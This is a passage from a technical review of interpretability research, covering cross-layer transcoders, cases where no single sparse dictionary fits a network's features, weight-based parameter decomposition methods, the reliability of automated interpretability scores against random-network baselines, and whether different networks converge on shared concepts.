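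Lange and colleagues also traced how Gemma continues the MIT software licence with the word "sell". Single-layer transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these made Gemma predict "selling" instead. In a made-up licence, suppressing them shifted its predictions towards other "-ing" words, such as "publishing" and "printing". The cross-layer transcoder had no such latents, and its circuit looked like pure memorisation. The experiment shows that the verb directions affect the output, but not that Gemma itself uses them as an intermediate step. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer account could be correct here.

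### Attempts at repair

Lange and colleagues consider the most promising repair to be penalising the length of each layer's decoder separately. In the XOR example, the shortcut and the two-step version would then both have a penalty of √2 + 1, so the loss would favour neither. The original crosscoder loss used the same sum of lengths, and it allowed latent decoupling. A reader who tried this repair on Qwen 3 saw little change in how latents were spread across layers. Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, say five, which would rule out only long shortcuts.

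Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, compared two ways of dividing a cross-layer transcoder's active latents among the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. One version used 10 in every layer. The other kept the same total of 360 but chose the highest-scoring latents across all layers, which reduced the unexplained variance from 27.64% to 27.07%. It used 12 to 14 latents in most of the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, and fewer than one on average in the last layer. Layer 3 got 13.8, more than its low error would suggest. They say this is consistent with a latent counting only once toward the total, however many layers it writes to. Fixing the number per layer keeps active latents from concentrating in early layers, but early latents can still write to every later layer, so it may not bring back the missing steps.

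The version with free allocation also gave more complete circuits, meaning more of the traced computation passed through latents instead of reconstruction error. But the XOR shortcut has no reconstruction error, so it would score perfectly on this measure.

Latents don't always crowd into the early layers when the loss puts little or no penalty on extra decoders. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) applied similar sparsity rules to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For image-patch tokens, each layer's latents mainly explained that layer's own output. Whether shortcuts appear therefore seems to depend on the network as well as the loss.

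### What an extra decoder costs

These problems come from how the loss penalizes a latent that writes to more than one layer or model. The table compares one latent that writes to N layers with N latents that each write to one layer. All values and direction lengths are 1, and the reconstructions are identical.

| What the loss limits | One latent for N layers | N latents for one layer each |
|---|---|---|
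| Sum of decoder lengths | N | N |
| Length of the joined decoders | √N | N |
| Number of active latents | 1 | N |

The first rule favours neither merging nor splitting, so it can split a concept that two models share. The other two rules favour merging, which is right if a feature persists from layer to layer but wrong if a later layer computes something new from it. The activations on the training inputs can look the same in both cases, as they do in the XOR network.

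Requiring a dictionary to fit every layer narrows the choice, because some that fit one layer fail on the next. But many dictionaries still fit all the layers equally well, and the design of the loss determines which of them is chosen. Each of the three rules favors either merging or splitting features unless it scores the two equally, in which case the result depends on dictionary size or the course of training. In the XOR network, cutting the connection between the blocks identifies the right circuit, but none of these losses includes that experiment.

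## A thousand animals and fifty attributes: when no single dictionary fits

The criteria so far are for choosing between ways of writing an activation as a sum of latents. Using them assumes that one such sum can contain every feature the network uses at that layer. A simple hypothetical network shows that this assumption can be false, even if every feature has its own direction.

### Two sets of features in one space

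Suppose a language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional part of its activations. Each of 50 attributes, such as size, furriness and tail length, has its own direction, and these directions are perpendicular. Each animal also has a direction, a weighted sum of the attribute directions.

Later computations, or circuits, use both kinds of direction. One circuit looks up facts about elephants by reading the elephant direction, which means taking its dot product with the activation. Another reads the furriness direction to predict that an animal may cause problems for someone with allergies. The network also uses the size direction for houses and economies, so a circuit that stores a fact about economic growth might read that direction too.

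Two attributes are enough to show the arithmetic. Let size be (1,0), furriness (0,1) and bear (0.6,0.8). When the text mentions a bear, the activation is (0.6,0.8). The bear circuit reads 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and the size circuit reads 0.6. The animal and the attributes each rebuild the activation exactly:

1·bear = (0.6,0.8)

0.6·size + 0.8·furriness = (0.6,0.8)

Now put all three directions in one dictionary and give each latent the value that its circuit reads:

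1·bear + 0.6·size + 0.8·furriness = (1.2,1.6)

This sum is twice the activation. Halving every latent's value corrects the sum, but the latents then no longer match what the circuits read. The bear circuit reads 1, of which 0.5 comes from the bear latent, 0.18 from size and 0.32 from furriness. The size circuit reads 0.6, half from the size latent and half from the bear latent.

The table gives the number of latents that contribute to each circuit in the full-sized network, counted over all inputs and ignoring the small overlaps between different animals.

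| Dictionary | Elephant circuit | Size circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 animals | 1 | 1,000 |
| 50 attributes | 50 | 1 |
| Both, at half value | 51 | 1,001 |

Each of the first two dictionaries makes one circuit simple and the other messy, and the combined dictionary makes both messy. Only a few animals are active on any one input, so the size circuit would have few connections at a time, but those connections would change from input to input.

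A sparse encoder with all 1,050 directions would describe an ordinary bear with the bear latent alone instead of halving the values, and an unusually furry one as a bear plus a little furriness. These descriptions are short and readable, but the furriness latent would be 0 for an ordinary bear, while the furriness circuit reads 0.8.

### The assumption that fails

Dictionary methods usually rely on three assumptions about the features at a layer:

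- Each feature i has a single value cᵢ on each input.
- The network can read that value along a direction fᵢ, so cᵢ ≈ fᵢ·x.
- The activation is the sum of all the features, so x = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

The first two hold for all 1,050 features. The third holds for the animals alone and for the attributes alone, but not for both together. It doesn't follow from the first two, because circuits can take any number of readings from a vector without those readings adding up to the vector.

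The animal dictionary is clearly sparser, since one animal latent replaces up to 50 attribute latents, so the two dictionaries are not tied. If the animals met the conditions of the uniqueness theorem from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, they would be the only efficient dictionary that fits exactly, but that dictionary would still leave out 50 features that the network uses.

Nobody has shown how often this happens in trained networks. The main reason to expect it is that separate circuits have little need to share one set of directions, even within a layer. GPT-2's Einstein latent, which a meta-SAE split into parts such as "German" and "science", may be an example. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) suggest that the Einstein direction points partly towards physics because the network applies physics-related computations to it. They tested their ideas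 only on toy networks, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

### Is an elephant a separate unit?

One objection is that the hypothetical network's elephant direction is just a mixture of grey, big, mammal and so on, as "blue square" is a mixture of blue and square, so the network has no elephant feature. It can't represent an elephant apart from its attributes, or distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with identical attributes. On this view, the attributes are the real units, and a good dictionary should contain only them.

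Defenders of the example accept that the elephant direction is a mixture of attributes but point out that a circuit reads that particular mixture. With only the attribute latents, a researcher would have to recognise the elephant circuit from 50 separate connections. If a mixture couldn't be a real unit, the same argument would make neurons the real units of any layer, because every direction is a mixture of neurons. The network can also, to some extent, combine animals with attributes. For example, it can represent an unusually cute rabbit by adding some of the "cute" direction to "rabbit". The rabbit circuit still responds, and the cuteness circuit reads a rabbit's usual cuteness plus the extra.

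The example can also be changed to give each animal its own label, using 50 dimensions for attributes and another 50 for labels. A dictionary of labels and attributes may then solve the problem, depending on what the circuits read. The elephant circuit has one connection if it reads only the label, but 51 if it reads the whole elephant direction, attributes included. The activations are the same in both cases, so only the weights can show which one holds.

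Another objection concerns fine-tuning. Suppose further training adds an attribute for whether an animal's name scores well in Scrabble. An old circuit for the fact that elephants fear mice still checks for "grey, big, mammal", while new circuits check for "grey, big, mammal, high-scoring". If the elephant had a separate label, old and new circuits would both use it. Here they use different combinations of attributes, so calling both combinations "elephant" would be misleading.

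The reply is that ordinary feature directions can also shift during fine-tuning, for instance to reduce interference with newly learned features. Old and new circuits in any network could then use slightly different elephant directions, and a good method should show both. This seems right for a description of one network at one time, which is all the example requires. The objection is stronger for someone who wants to follow a concept through training, because a shared label would link the two circuits and similar directions might not.

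### Splitting the weights instead

If circuits read different sets of directions, a researcher could look for the circuits first and then see which directions they read. The simplest part of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix, uvᵀ, which reads the activation along v and writes the result along u. Splitting a matrix W into such parts gives

Wx = u₁(v₁·x) + u₂(v₂·x) + …

One part of the weights can read "bear" from the activation with a value of 1, while another reads "size" with a value of 0.6. Both readings are correct, and nothing is counted twice, because the parts must add up to the weights rather than to the activation.

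However, a weight matrix also has many decompositions. The 2 × 2 identity matrix, for example, is the sum of two rank-one parts for every pair of perpendicular directions. Braun and colleagues therefore set three aims for what they call parameter components:

- **Faithful:** the components add up to the network's original weights.
- **Minimal:** the network needs as few of them as possible on each input.
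- **Simple:** each component has low rank and spans few layers.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the network's output. It keeps the few that contribute most and trains them to reproduce the output without the rest. Other losses encourage the components to sum to the network's parameters and to have low rank.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose correct parts they believed they knew. One network compresses five features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its weight matrix has one column per feature, and an input uses only the columns for its active features. APD recovered the five columns with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but at only 89% of their length. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, can return at most two parts of this matrix. Another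 network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, although some components also computed part of a second function. When the neurons were split into two layers of 25, the components spanned both layers, and more of them mixed functions.

APD needed a lot of tuning, and each component took as much memory as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more efficient method, SPD, in which each component is a rank-one part of a single weight matrix. A small learned function gives each component an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. Training multiplies the component by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the network's output. A component with g = 0 must therefore be removable, fully or partly, alone or with others, without changing the output. Another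 penalty keeps the importances low.

On the five-feature network, SPD's average cosine was 1.000 and the lengths were within 1% of the originals. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey then inserted a 2 × 2 identity matrix into the middle of the network. SPD found five parts for the original matrix and two for the identity, and the spare parts shrank almost to nothing. APD failed this test. The two identity parts are active together on almost every input, so if they are grouped into one rank-two component, the choice of axes doesn't matter.

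### Two methods, two answers

APD and SPD have the same aims, but they decomposed the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons differently. Both split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 parts, one per function. APD split the matrix that reads from the neurons into about 100 parts as well, while SPD split it into 50 rank-one parts that were active together, which amounts to a single component containing the whole matrix.

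Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and that APD's answer came from a poor choice of how many components to keep, though they had not been sure of the correct answer beforehand. SPD's answer also depends on how strongly it penalizes importance. When they set the penalty too high, SPD split the second matrix into roughly one part per function, much as APD had, and when they set it too low, single functions used many parts of the first matrix. The high penalty also raised the reconstruction loss, which is some evidence against it besides the number of parts. Even so, the three aims did not determine the answer in a network with only 50 neurons.

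### A whole language model

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues scaled the approach to the small language model on which they had also tested transcoders, which has 67 million parameters. They split 24 of its weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one parts. About 10,000 of these stayed in use, and each token needed 205 on average. Keeping only the parts marked as important raised the next-word loss from 2.71 to 2.94, the same loss the model had after about 12% of its training.

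Their method, called VPD, adds the search for the most damaging removals described earlier, which discourages feature splitting. If VPD replaced one general part with two narrow copies, each for half of the inputs, the search could switch the unneeded copy back on for any input and make the output far too large. In four runs, the number of available parts ranged from half to four times the original, but VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder latents in use rose almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is good evidence that VPD's results depend less on dictionary size than transcoders' do, although the runs could still have found different parts.

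VPD also allows overlaps like those between animals and attributes. In one attention matrix, one part is active on the word "it", and another is active on words that often come before a form of "to be", such as "there" and "it". The same "it" can therefore activate both the narrow part and the broad one, so VPD doesn't require choosing between them. This doesn't establish that an SAE would fail on such tokens.

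To test whether a part does what it seems to do, Bushnaq and colleagues edited one that predicts the end of emoticons. Changing its output direction made the model more likely to write "o" after a colon. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects than the edit. With only ten examples, it had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more on text in general. The team deliberately picked a behaviour that seemed to depend on a few specialised parts, so this is limited evidence about the rest of the decomposition.

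### The choices that remain

Researchers using VPD have to choose the weight of each of the five terms in its loss, and how severe a search the decomposition should survive. If the search is too weak, the parts may amount to a lookup table for the training data. A search that is too strong can rule out a good, short description by exploiting small amounts of noise from unused circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest basing the decision on which parts a researcher might want to remove, so the right decomposition depends partly on its purpose.

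Simplicity is also hard to define. Some rank-one parts did two unrelated jobs, one when their reading was positive and another when it was negative. VPD therefore penalises parts that are important too often, but Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no principled general measure of a part's simplicity. Rank also depends on how a network divides its work into layers. Braun and colleagues note that the same computation can have a higher rank when it spans two layers than when it fits in one.

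The rank-one parts then need grouping into larger components. VPD searches for the grouping with the shortest description, using a setting that Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune carefully. It groups only parts that are important at the same token, so it can miss circuits that connect different tokens. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* instead groups SPD's parts by how strongly their importances correlate across inputs.

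*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) narrows the choice by using activations as well as weights. It trains an SAE-like dictionary and a weight decomposition together, with each latent switching one rank-one part on or off. The parts must reproduce the output of a single matrix, which is an easier training signal than the output of the whole network. On a matrix from Gemma 2 2B, a language model picked out the text that didn't belong with a part's other examples 62% of the time, compared with 20% for VPD, which is the same as guessing. Adding the single-matrix loss to VPD improved its parts, so some of the gap comes from the training signal rather than the link to activations.

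The link also brings back the assumption that failed for the animals, because the shared latents must add up to the activation. If those latents were the 1,000 animals, the elephant latent would switch on a single part that had to implement both the elephant circuit and the size circuit. The size circuit would again be split into a thousand pieces, this time in the weights.

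## Random networks: does being interpretable single out a dictionary?

Decomposing a network's activations or weights produces thousands of parts. An obvious criterion is to prefer the dictionary whose latents people can understand. A large dictionary has too many latents for people to interpret them all, so language models do most of this work, and researchers compare dictionaries by the resulting interpretability scores.

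### Scoring a description

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) described a procedure that others have since adopted. They ran a model on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they gave 40 passages on which it fired, with the active tokens marked, to Llama 3.1 70B and asked for a short description. One latent fired on passages such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". Its description said roughly that it fires on prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often a return or reversal.

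A scoring model then receives the description and some new passages, and predicts where the latent fires. In detection scoring, it predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and it predicts whether the latent fires on those tokens. In simulation, an older method that takes more compute, it predicts the latent's value at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

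Suppose the scorer gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 to four passages on which the latent fires, and 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to four on which it doesn't. With a cutoff of 0.5, the scorer is right about six of the eight, an accuracy of 0.75. Another common measure, AUROC, is the fraction of pairs, with one passage from each group, in which the passage that makes the latent fire has the higher probability. Here that is 15 of 16, or 0.94. Guessing would give 0.5 on either measure.

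Scores also depend on the choice of test passages. Tests often use equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so a description that is right about 90% of each kind has an accuracy of 0.90. But if the latent fires on one in 1,000 passages of ordinary text, it would fire on fewer than 1% of the passages that match this description. Exceptions are also easy to miss. The "starts with S" latent that didn't fire on "short" would still score almost perfectly, because few randomly chosen inactive passages contain that word.

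### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model's initial weights, before any training
- new random weights, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix
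- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens when they enter and leave the model)
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word never had the same vector twice

They scored 100 latents from each SAE by fuzzing, using AUROC. The control scored about as well as guessing, with four of its latents between 0.46 and 0.57. Sixteen latents from the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model scored between 0.63 and 0.99. On average, the versions with random weights scored much closer to the trained model than to the control. Detection scoring gave a similar result, as did SAEs trained on ten times as much text.

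The scores also failed to identify poor dictionaries. Heap and colleagues trained some very small SAEs with k = 4 on the billion-parameter model. These SAEs reconstructed activations clearly less well, but their latents were about as easy to describe.

Many latents from the random networks fired on a single word, such as "papers", "small" or "tasks", so their activity was easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. This spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Some trained latents responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. The random networks had no such latents, a difference that average scores did not show.

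Researchers made the same point in a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One of them quoted a control that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights, which also produced many single-token latents. The other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and Anthropic's researchers could find no sensible interpretation for them. Reproducibility also separated trained from random weights in GPT-2, where the group of stable latents collapsed when the weights were random. Heap and colleagues' experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against average scores than against SAEs, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks.

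### Structure inherited from the text

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks have readable latents. One is that text is already sparse, since each position holds only one of many thousands of possible tokens. If an activation is x = Dz, with a sparse code z, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying by W changes the directions but leaves the code the same. An SAE trained on Wx could therefore find latents that fire on exactly the same inputs as before, even though W is untrained.

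The other explanation is that random layers may add sparsity of their own. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network with ReLU neurons, SAEs could reconstruct the outputs with sparser codes than they needed for the inputs. They leave open which explanation matters more in a transformer. A trained network may use inherited structure, since it needs information about which word it is processing, but a high score can't show that it does.

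### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE rather than the network, in the same set of sanity checks as the synthetic test with 3,200 known features. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training. A soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. With a frozen encoder, the SAE can learn directions and firing thresholds, but the weights that score each latent stay random.

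Interpretability, measured as average detection accuracy, was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen version. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents above 0.7. The table gives the other results for one SAE design at an L0 of 160.

| Version | Variance explained | Classification with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
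| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted versions match trained SAEs, but they compare the trained SAE with whichever restricted version did best on each measure. No single version matched it on every measure. Across two models and several layers and designs, the trained SAE was significantly better on variance explained in all 30 comparisons, on classification in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30.

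The editing score also makes the gaps look smaller than they are. It is the average of two scores, one for changing the intended fact, such as the country Paris is in, and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail the first test completely and pass the second. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is only slightly better than that. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so those comparisons are not very informative.

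The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The encoder is also free to learn, and it determines when a latent fires, which is all the interpretability score depends on. Freezing the encoder is therefore a better test of that score, and doing so lowered it. However, raising the decoder's minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered classification only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681, so the decoder's freedom to move probably doesn't fully explain its results.

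The soft-frozen result still counts against using interpretability to identify one dictionary. Suppose latents from two runs, with perpendicular random starts, both move as far towards the same feature as the constraint allows. Their cosine similarity would be only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so they would count as different latents under the usual 0.7 threshold, even though both could fire on the same passages and have the same excellent description.

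In the synthetic test where some features were much rarer than others, the three SAE designs other than TopK explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. TopK did best on that test and on a separate benchmark with correlated features, but on Gemma the restricted versions of TopK again came close to the trained version. Synthetic features have no associated text to describe, so the synthetic part of the work tests reconstruction rather than readability.

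Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Their classification and editing tests came from SAEBench, a test suite that Chanin audited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Chanin recommends abandoning two of SAEBench's other measures and found the rest noisier than researchers had assumed. Small gaps between trained and restricted SAEs are therefore weak evidence in either direction.

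### Scoring the same latent again

A criterion for choosing between dictionaries should at least give similar results when the test is repeated. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored latents from Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B after changing the text source, the passages drawn from it, the model that writes the descriptions, or the wording of the descriptions. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents. A value near 1 means that the same latents score well every time, and a value near 0 means that a latent's score in one test barely helps predict its score in another.

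Drawing new passages from the same collection gave values of 0.35 for fuzzing, 0.18 for detection and about 0 for simulation on Pythia. The ten best latents by detection or simulation in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as often as expected by chance. Rewording the descriptions had little effect on detection (0.82) but a large effect on fuzzing (0.24), which suggests fuzzing partly measures phrasing. On every measure, these choices together accounted for more of the variation than the SAE's design did.

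Heap and colleagues also used fuzzing as their main score. Their conclusion is safer than this suggests, because they compared averages over 100 latents and checked them with detection. A researcher who uses a single score to select one latent for further study has much weaker evidence.

A low score may reflect a bad description instead of an unreadable latent. One latent from a random Pythia network fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its description was of a noun for someone with authority over something. For this reason, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) proposes measuring latents' interpretability without using written descriptions.

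### Human concepts as the standard

One argument for preferring interpretable dictionaries is that researchers train dictionaries to make sense of activations they can't understand directly. A dictionary that nobody can read fails at that purpose, however faithful it is. Interpretability may also be some evidence of accuracy, because representing many of the things people write about would help a model predict human writing.

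A network may also compute with quantities that people have no simple words for. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. Keeping only high-scoring latents would discard it, even though its effect on the output is easy to state. By contrast, latents for single words score well even in a network that computes nothing useful.

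The argument from purpose seems right to make readability a minimum requirement for a tool that people will use, but it doesn't justify treating the most readable dictionary as the most accurate. If we did that, a network that used unfamiliar concepts would always appear to use familiar ones, because we would be selecting for them.

### Making the score informative

Reporting scores for both the trained network and a randomised copy would show how much of the score depends on training. Comparing latents with a similar spread over tokens would stop single-word latents from dominating the result. Korznikov and colleagues also recommend training their three restricted versions alongside any new SAE, with several seeds, and reporting the gap on each measure separately. Test passages should include near misses, which fit the description but don't activate the latent, so that exceptions such as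 "short" lower the score.

These controls only test when a latent fires, while Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring tests how it affects the model's output. They change a latent's value while the model writes, then measure how much this raises the probability a scorer assigns to the latent's description after reading the text. If the probability is 0.02 after normal text and 0.08 after altered text, the score is log(0.08/0.02), or about 1.39. They compare interventions of equal strength, because a large enough change can make a model repeat one word endlessly, which is very easy to describe. Interventions also need random baselines, because the soft-frozen SAE did so well at editing facts. Researchers could also use a network with known units, such as the Sparse Transformer, to check whether the latents with the best scores are the ones that match a neuron.

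More than one dictionary could get a perfect interpretability score. "Blue", "square" and "blue square" are all easy to describe, so the six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries for coloured shapes could both score 1. Many latents that appear in only one training run are also interpretable. Interventions can break a tie if the network uses only one of the dictionaries, but in the example with a thousand animals and fifty attributes, the network uses both, so both would pass.

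## Different networks, same concepts: agreement as a criterion

Two SAEs trained on one network from different seeds can agree on something peculiar to that network. Agreement between SAEs trained on different networks is less likely to be accidental, since the networks have different weights and often different sizes and training data. This suggests preferring a dictionary whose latents also appear in other networks.

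### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The researcher John Wentworth has given a general reason to expect such agreement. In a box of gas, collisions soon scramble almost all information about the individual molecules, leaving only a handful of numbers, such as energy, volume and particle count, that help predict the gas's later behavior. Wentworth argues that this is true whoever observes the gas, so a human, an alien and an AI should all settle on the same numbers. The natural abstraction hypothesis extends this to the rest of the world. It holds that most systems have short summaries of this kind, that many different learners will converge on roughly the same ones, and that many human concepts are among them.

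Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one part of this is provable. They start from a problem raised by Quine, that two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal variables. A "latent" in their sense is a hidden variable in a probabilistic model, not a unit of a dictionary. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observed parts of the world. A variable Λ is a natural latent over them if it meets two conditions:

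- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two photographs of the same object, one of the nine coloured shapes from the section on sparsity. Both photographs show the object's colour and shape, and each is lit brightly or dimly, independently of the other.

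| Candidate for Λ | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | No | Yes |
| Colour and shape | Yes | Yes |
| Colour, shape and the first photograph's lighting | Yes | No |

Colour alone is not enough, because the photographs still share a shape. The last candidate fails because nobody can infer the lighting in the first photograph from the second.

### Why two natural latents carry the same information

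Suppose that Λ satisfies mediation and another variable, Λ′, satisfies redundancy. Once Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both of these equal Λ′, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it never varies. Λ′ is therefore constant once Λ is fixed, so Λ determines Λ′. If both variables are natural latents, the same argument applies with their roles swapped, so each determines the other.

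The guarantee extends to learners that don't use a natural latent. If a second learner makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and its hidden variables account for all the dependence between the two, those variables determine the first learner's natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, among variables that satisfy mediation, only natural latents have this guarantee. This is because the second learner could use X₁ or X₂ itself as its hidden variable, so the first learner's variable has to be recoverable from each.

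Real cases meet the conditions only approximately. If mediation fails by ε₁ bits and redundancy by ε₂, then Λ determines Λ′ to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. Given the bias, the two batches are exactly independent, so ε₁ = 0. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, so the bias must determine that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

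A natural latent does not always exist. If one photograph in ten were too blurred to show the shape, nothing would satisfy both conditions exactly. Colour and shape together would come close, since seeing either photograph would leave only about 0.16 bits of uncertainty in them.

### The same information in different dictionaries

The theorem fixes the information a dictionary's latents carry, but not their directions, their number or how many are active at once. For example, six latents for the separate colours and shapes carry the same 3.17 bits as nine latents for the combinations, or as a single latent with nine possible values. Each of these codes determines the others, so they count as one variable under the theorem.

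The choice of X₁ and X₂ affects how finely the world is divided. If the photographs show two objects with unrelated shapes painted from the same tin, the natural latent is colour alone. If they show two unpainted objects from the same mould, it is shape. One could use such pairs to argue for separate colour and shape latents, while two photographs of one object favour a combined latent. The theorem doesn't determine which pair to use. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the learners already agree on how to divide what they observe.

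Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) find a similar limit in a different way in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*. They assume only that a smooth, invertible function turns hidden variables into observations, which is too little to recover every hidden variable. Preferring models with few dependencies between hidden and observed variables can still separate what two groups of observations share from what belongs to only one of them. If colour, shape and lighting all varied smoothly, this would separate colour and shape from lighting, but it could leave colour and shape mixed together. Separating those two requires observations that depend on the hidden variables in more varied ways.

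### Recovery up to a linear map

A theorem about classifiers comes closer to fixing directions. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, build on a 2024 result by Reizinger and colleagues. Suppose that some hidden variables s, such as which objects are present, generate an image through a complicated nonlinear process. A network turns the image into an activation x, and a linear classifier reads the image's category from x. Under certain assumptions about how the images arise, if the network and classifier together reach the lowest possible classification loss, then

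x = As

for some matrix A. The network has undone the nonlinear process, apart from a linear map. Klindt and colleagues also illustrate this in a trained image model, where the activation for a picture of an elephant plus the activation for a pink ball is close to the activation for a picture of both.

The theorem does not determine A. Suppose one network's activation is (s₁, s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are hidden variables, and another's is (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂). You can convert either into the other, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one pair of axes. If s₁ and s₂ rarely occur together, a sparse dictionary for the second network will contain the directions (1,1) and (1,−1), one for each variable. But the directions then depend on the sparsity criterion, which can produce bad ones for all the reasons given earlier.

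The two steps also rest on mismatched assumptions. The theorem requires as many activation dimensions as hidden variables, which rules out superposition. It assumes the variables lie on a sphere, where typically all of them are nonzero, whereas sparse coding needs most of them to be zero. Klindt and colleagues list both mismatches as open problems. No one knows whether a real network reaches the required optimum.

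Even a perfect linear relation between two networks' activations would not help choose a dictionary. If x₂ = Mx₁ for every input and Dz reconstructs x₁ exactly, then (MD)z reconstructs x₂ exactly with the same codes z. The six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries therefore both carry over to the second network, as does any dictionary that mixes unrelated features.

### Tests of the Platonic representation hypothesis

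In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that as models become more capable, their activations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model is trained only on images and another only on text. The main evidence came from 1,024 pairs of images and captions. For each pair, they found the ten nearest images by an image model's activations and the ten nearest captions by a language model's activations, then counted how many of the ten matched. The overlap with the image model was greater for more capable language models.

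Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) narrowed the claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, finding that larger models can score higher because of how similarity is measured. Some measures compare the overall arrangement of the inputs, and their scores are above zero even for unrelated activations and rise with the activations' width. Researchers also tend to report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between images and captions to find the score expected by chance, and corrected for it. The trend with model size then largely disappeared for the overall measures but remained for neighbour overlap.

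Koepke, Zverev and colleagues tested neighbour overlap with far more data in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). With ten neighbours, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 candidates to 0.008 among 15 million. The overlap between models trained on the same kind of data stayed stable. When there are few candidates, the nearest neighbours of a car may be any other cars, but with millions, the image model finds cars in the same pose while the language model finds captions about the same model of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text share broad categories but not finer structure. If that carries over to dictionaries, a latent for cars would have a counterpart in the other network more often than a latent for a car's pose, and agreement between the networks would depend on how narrow the latents are.

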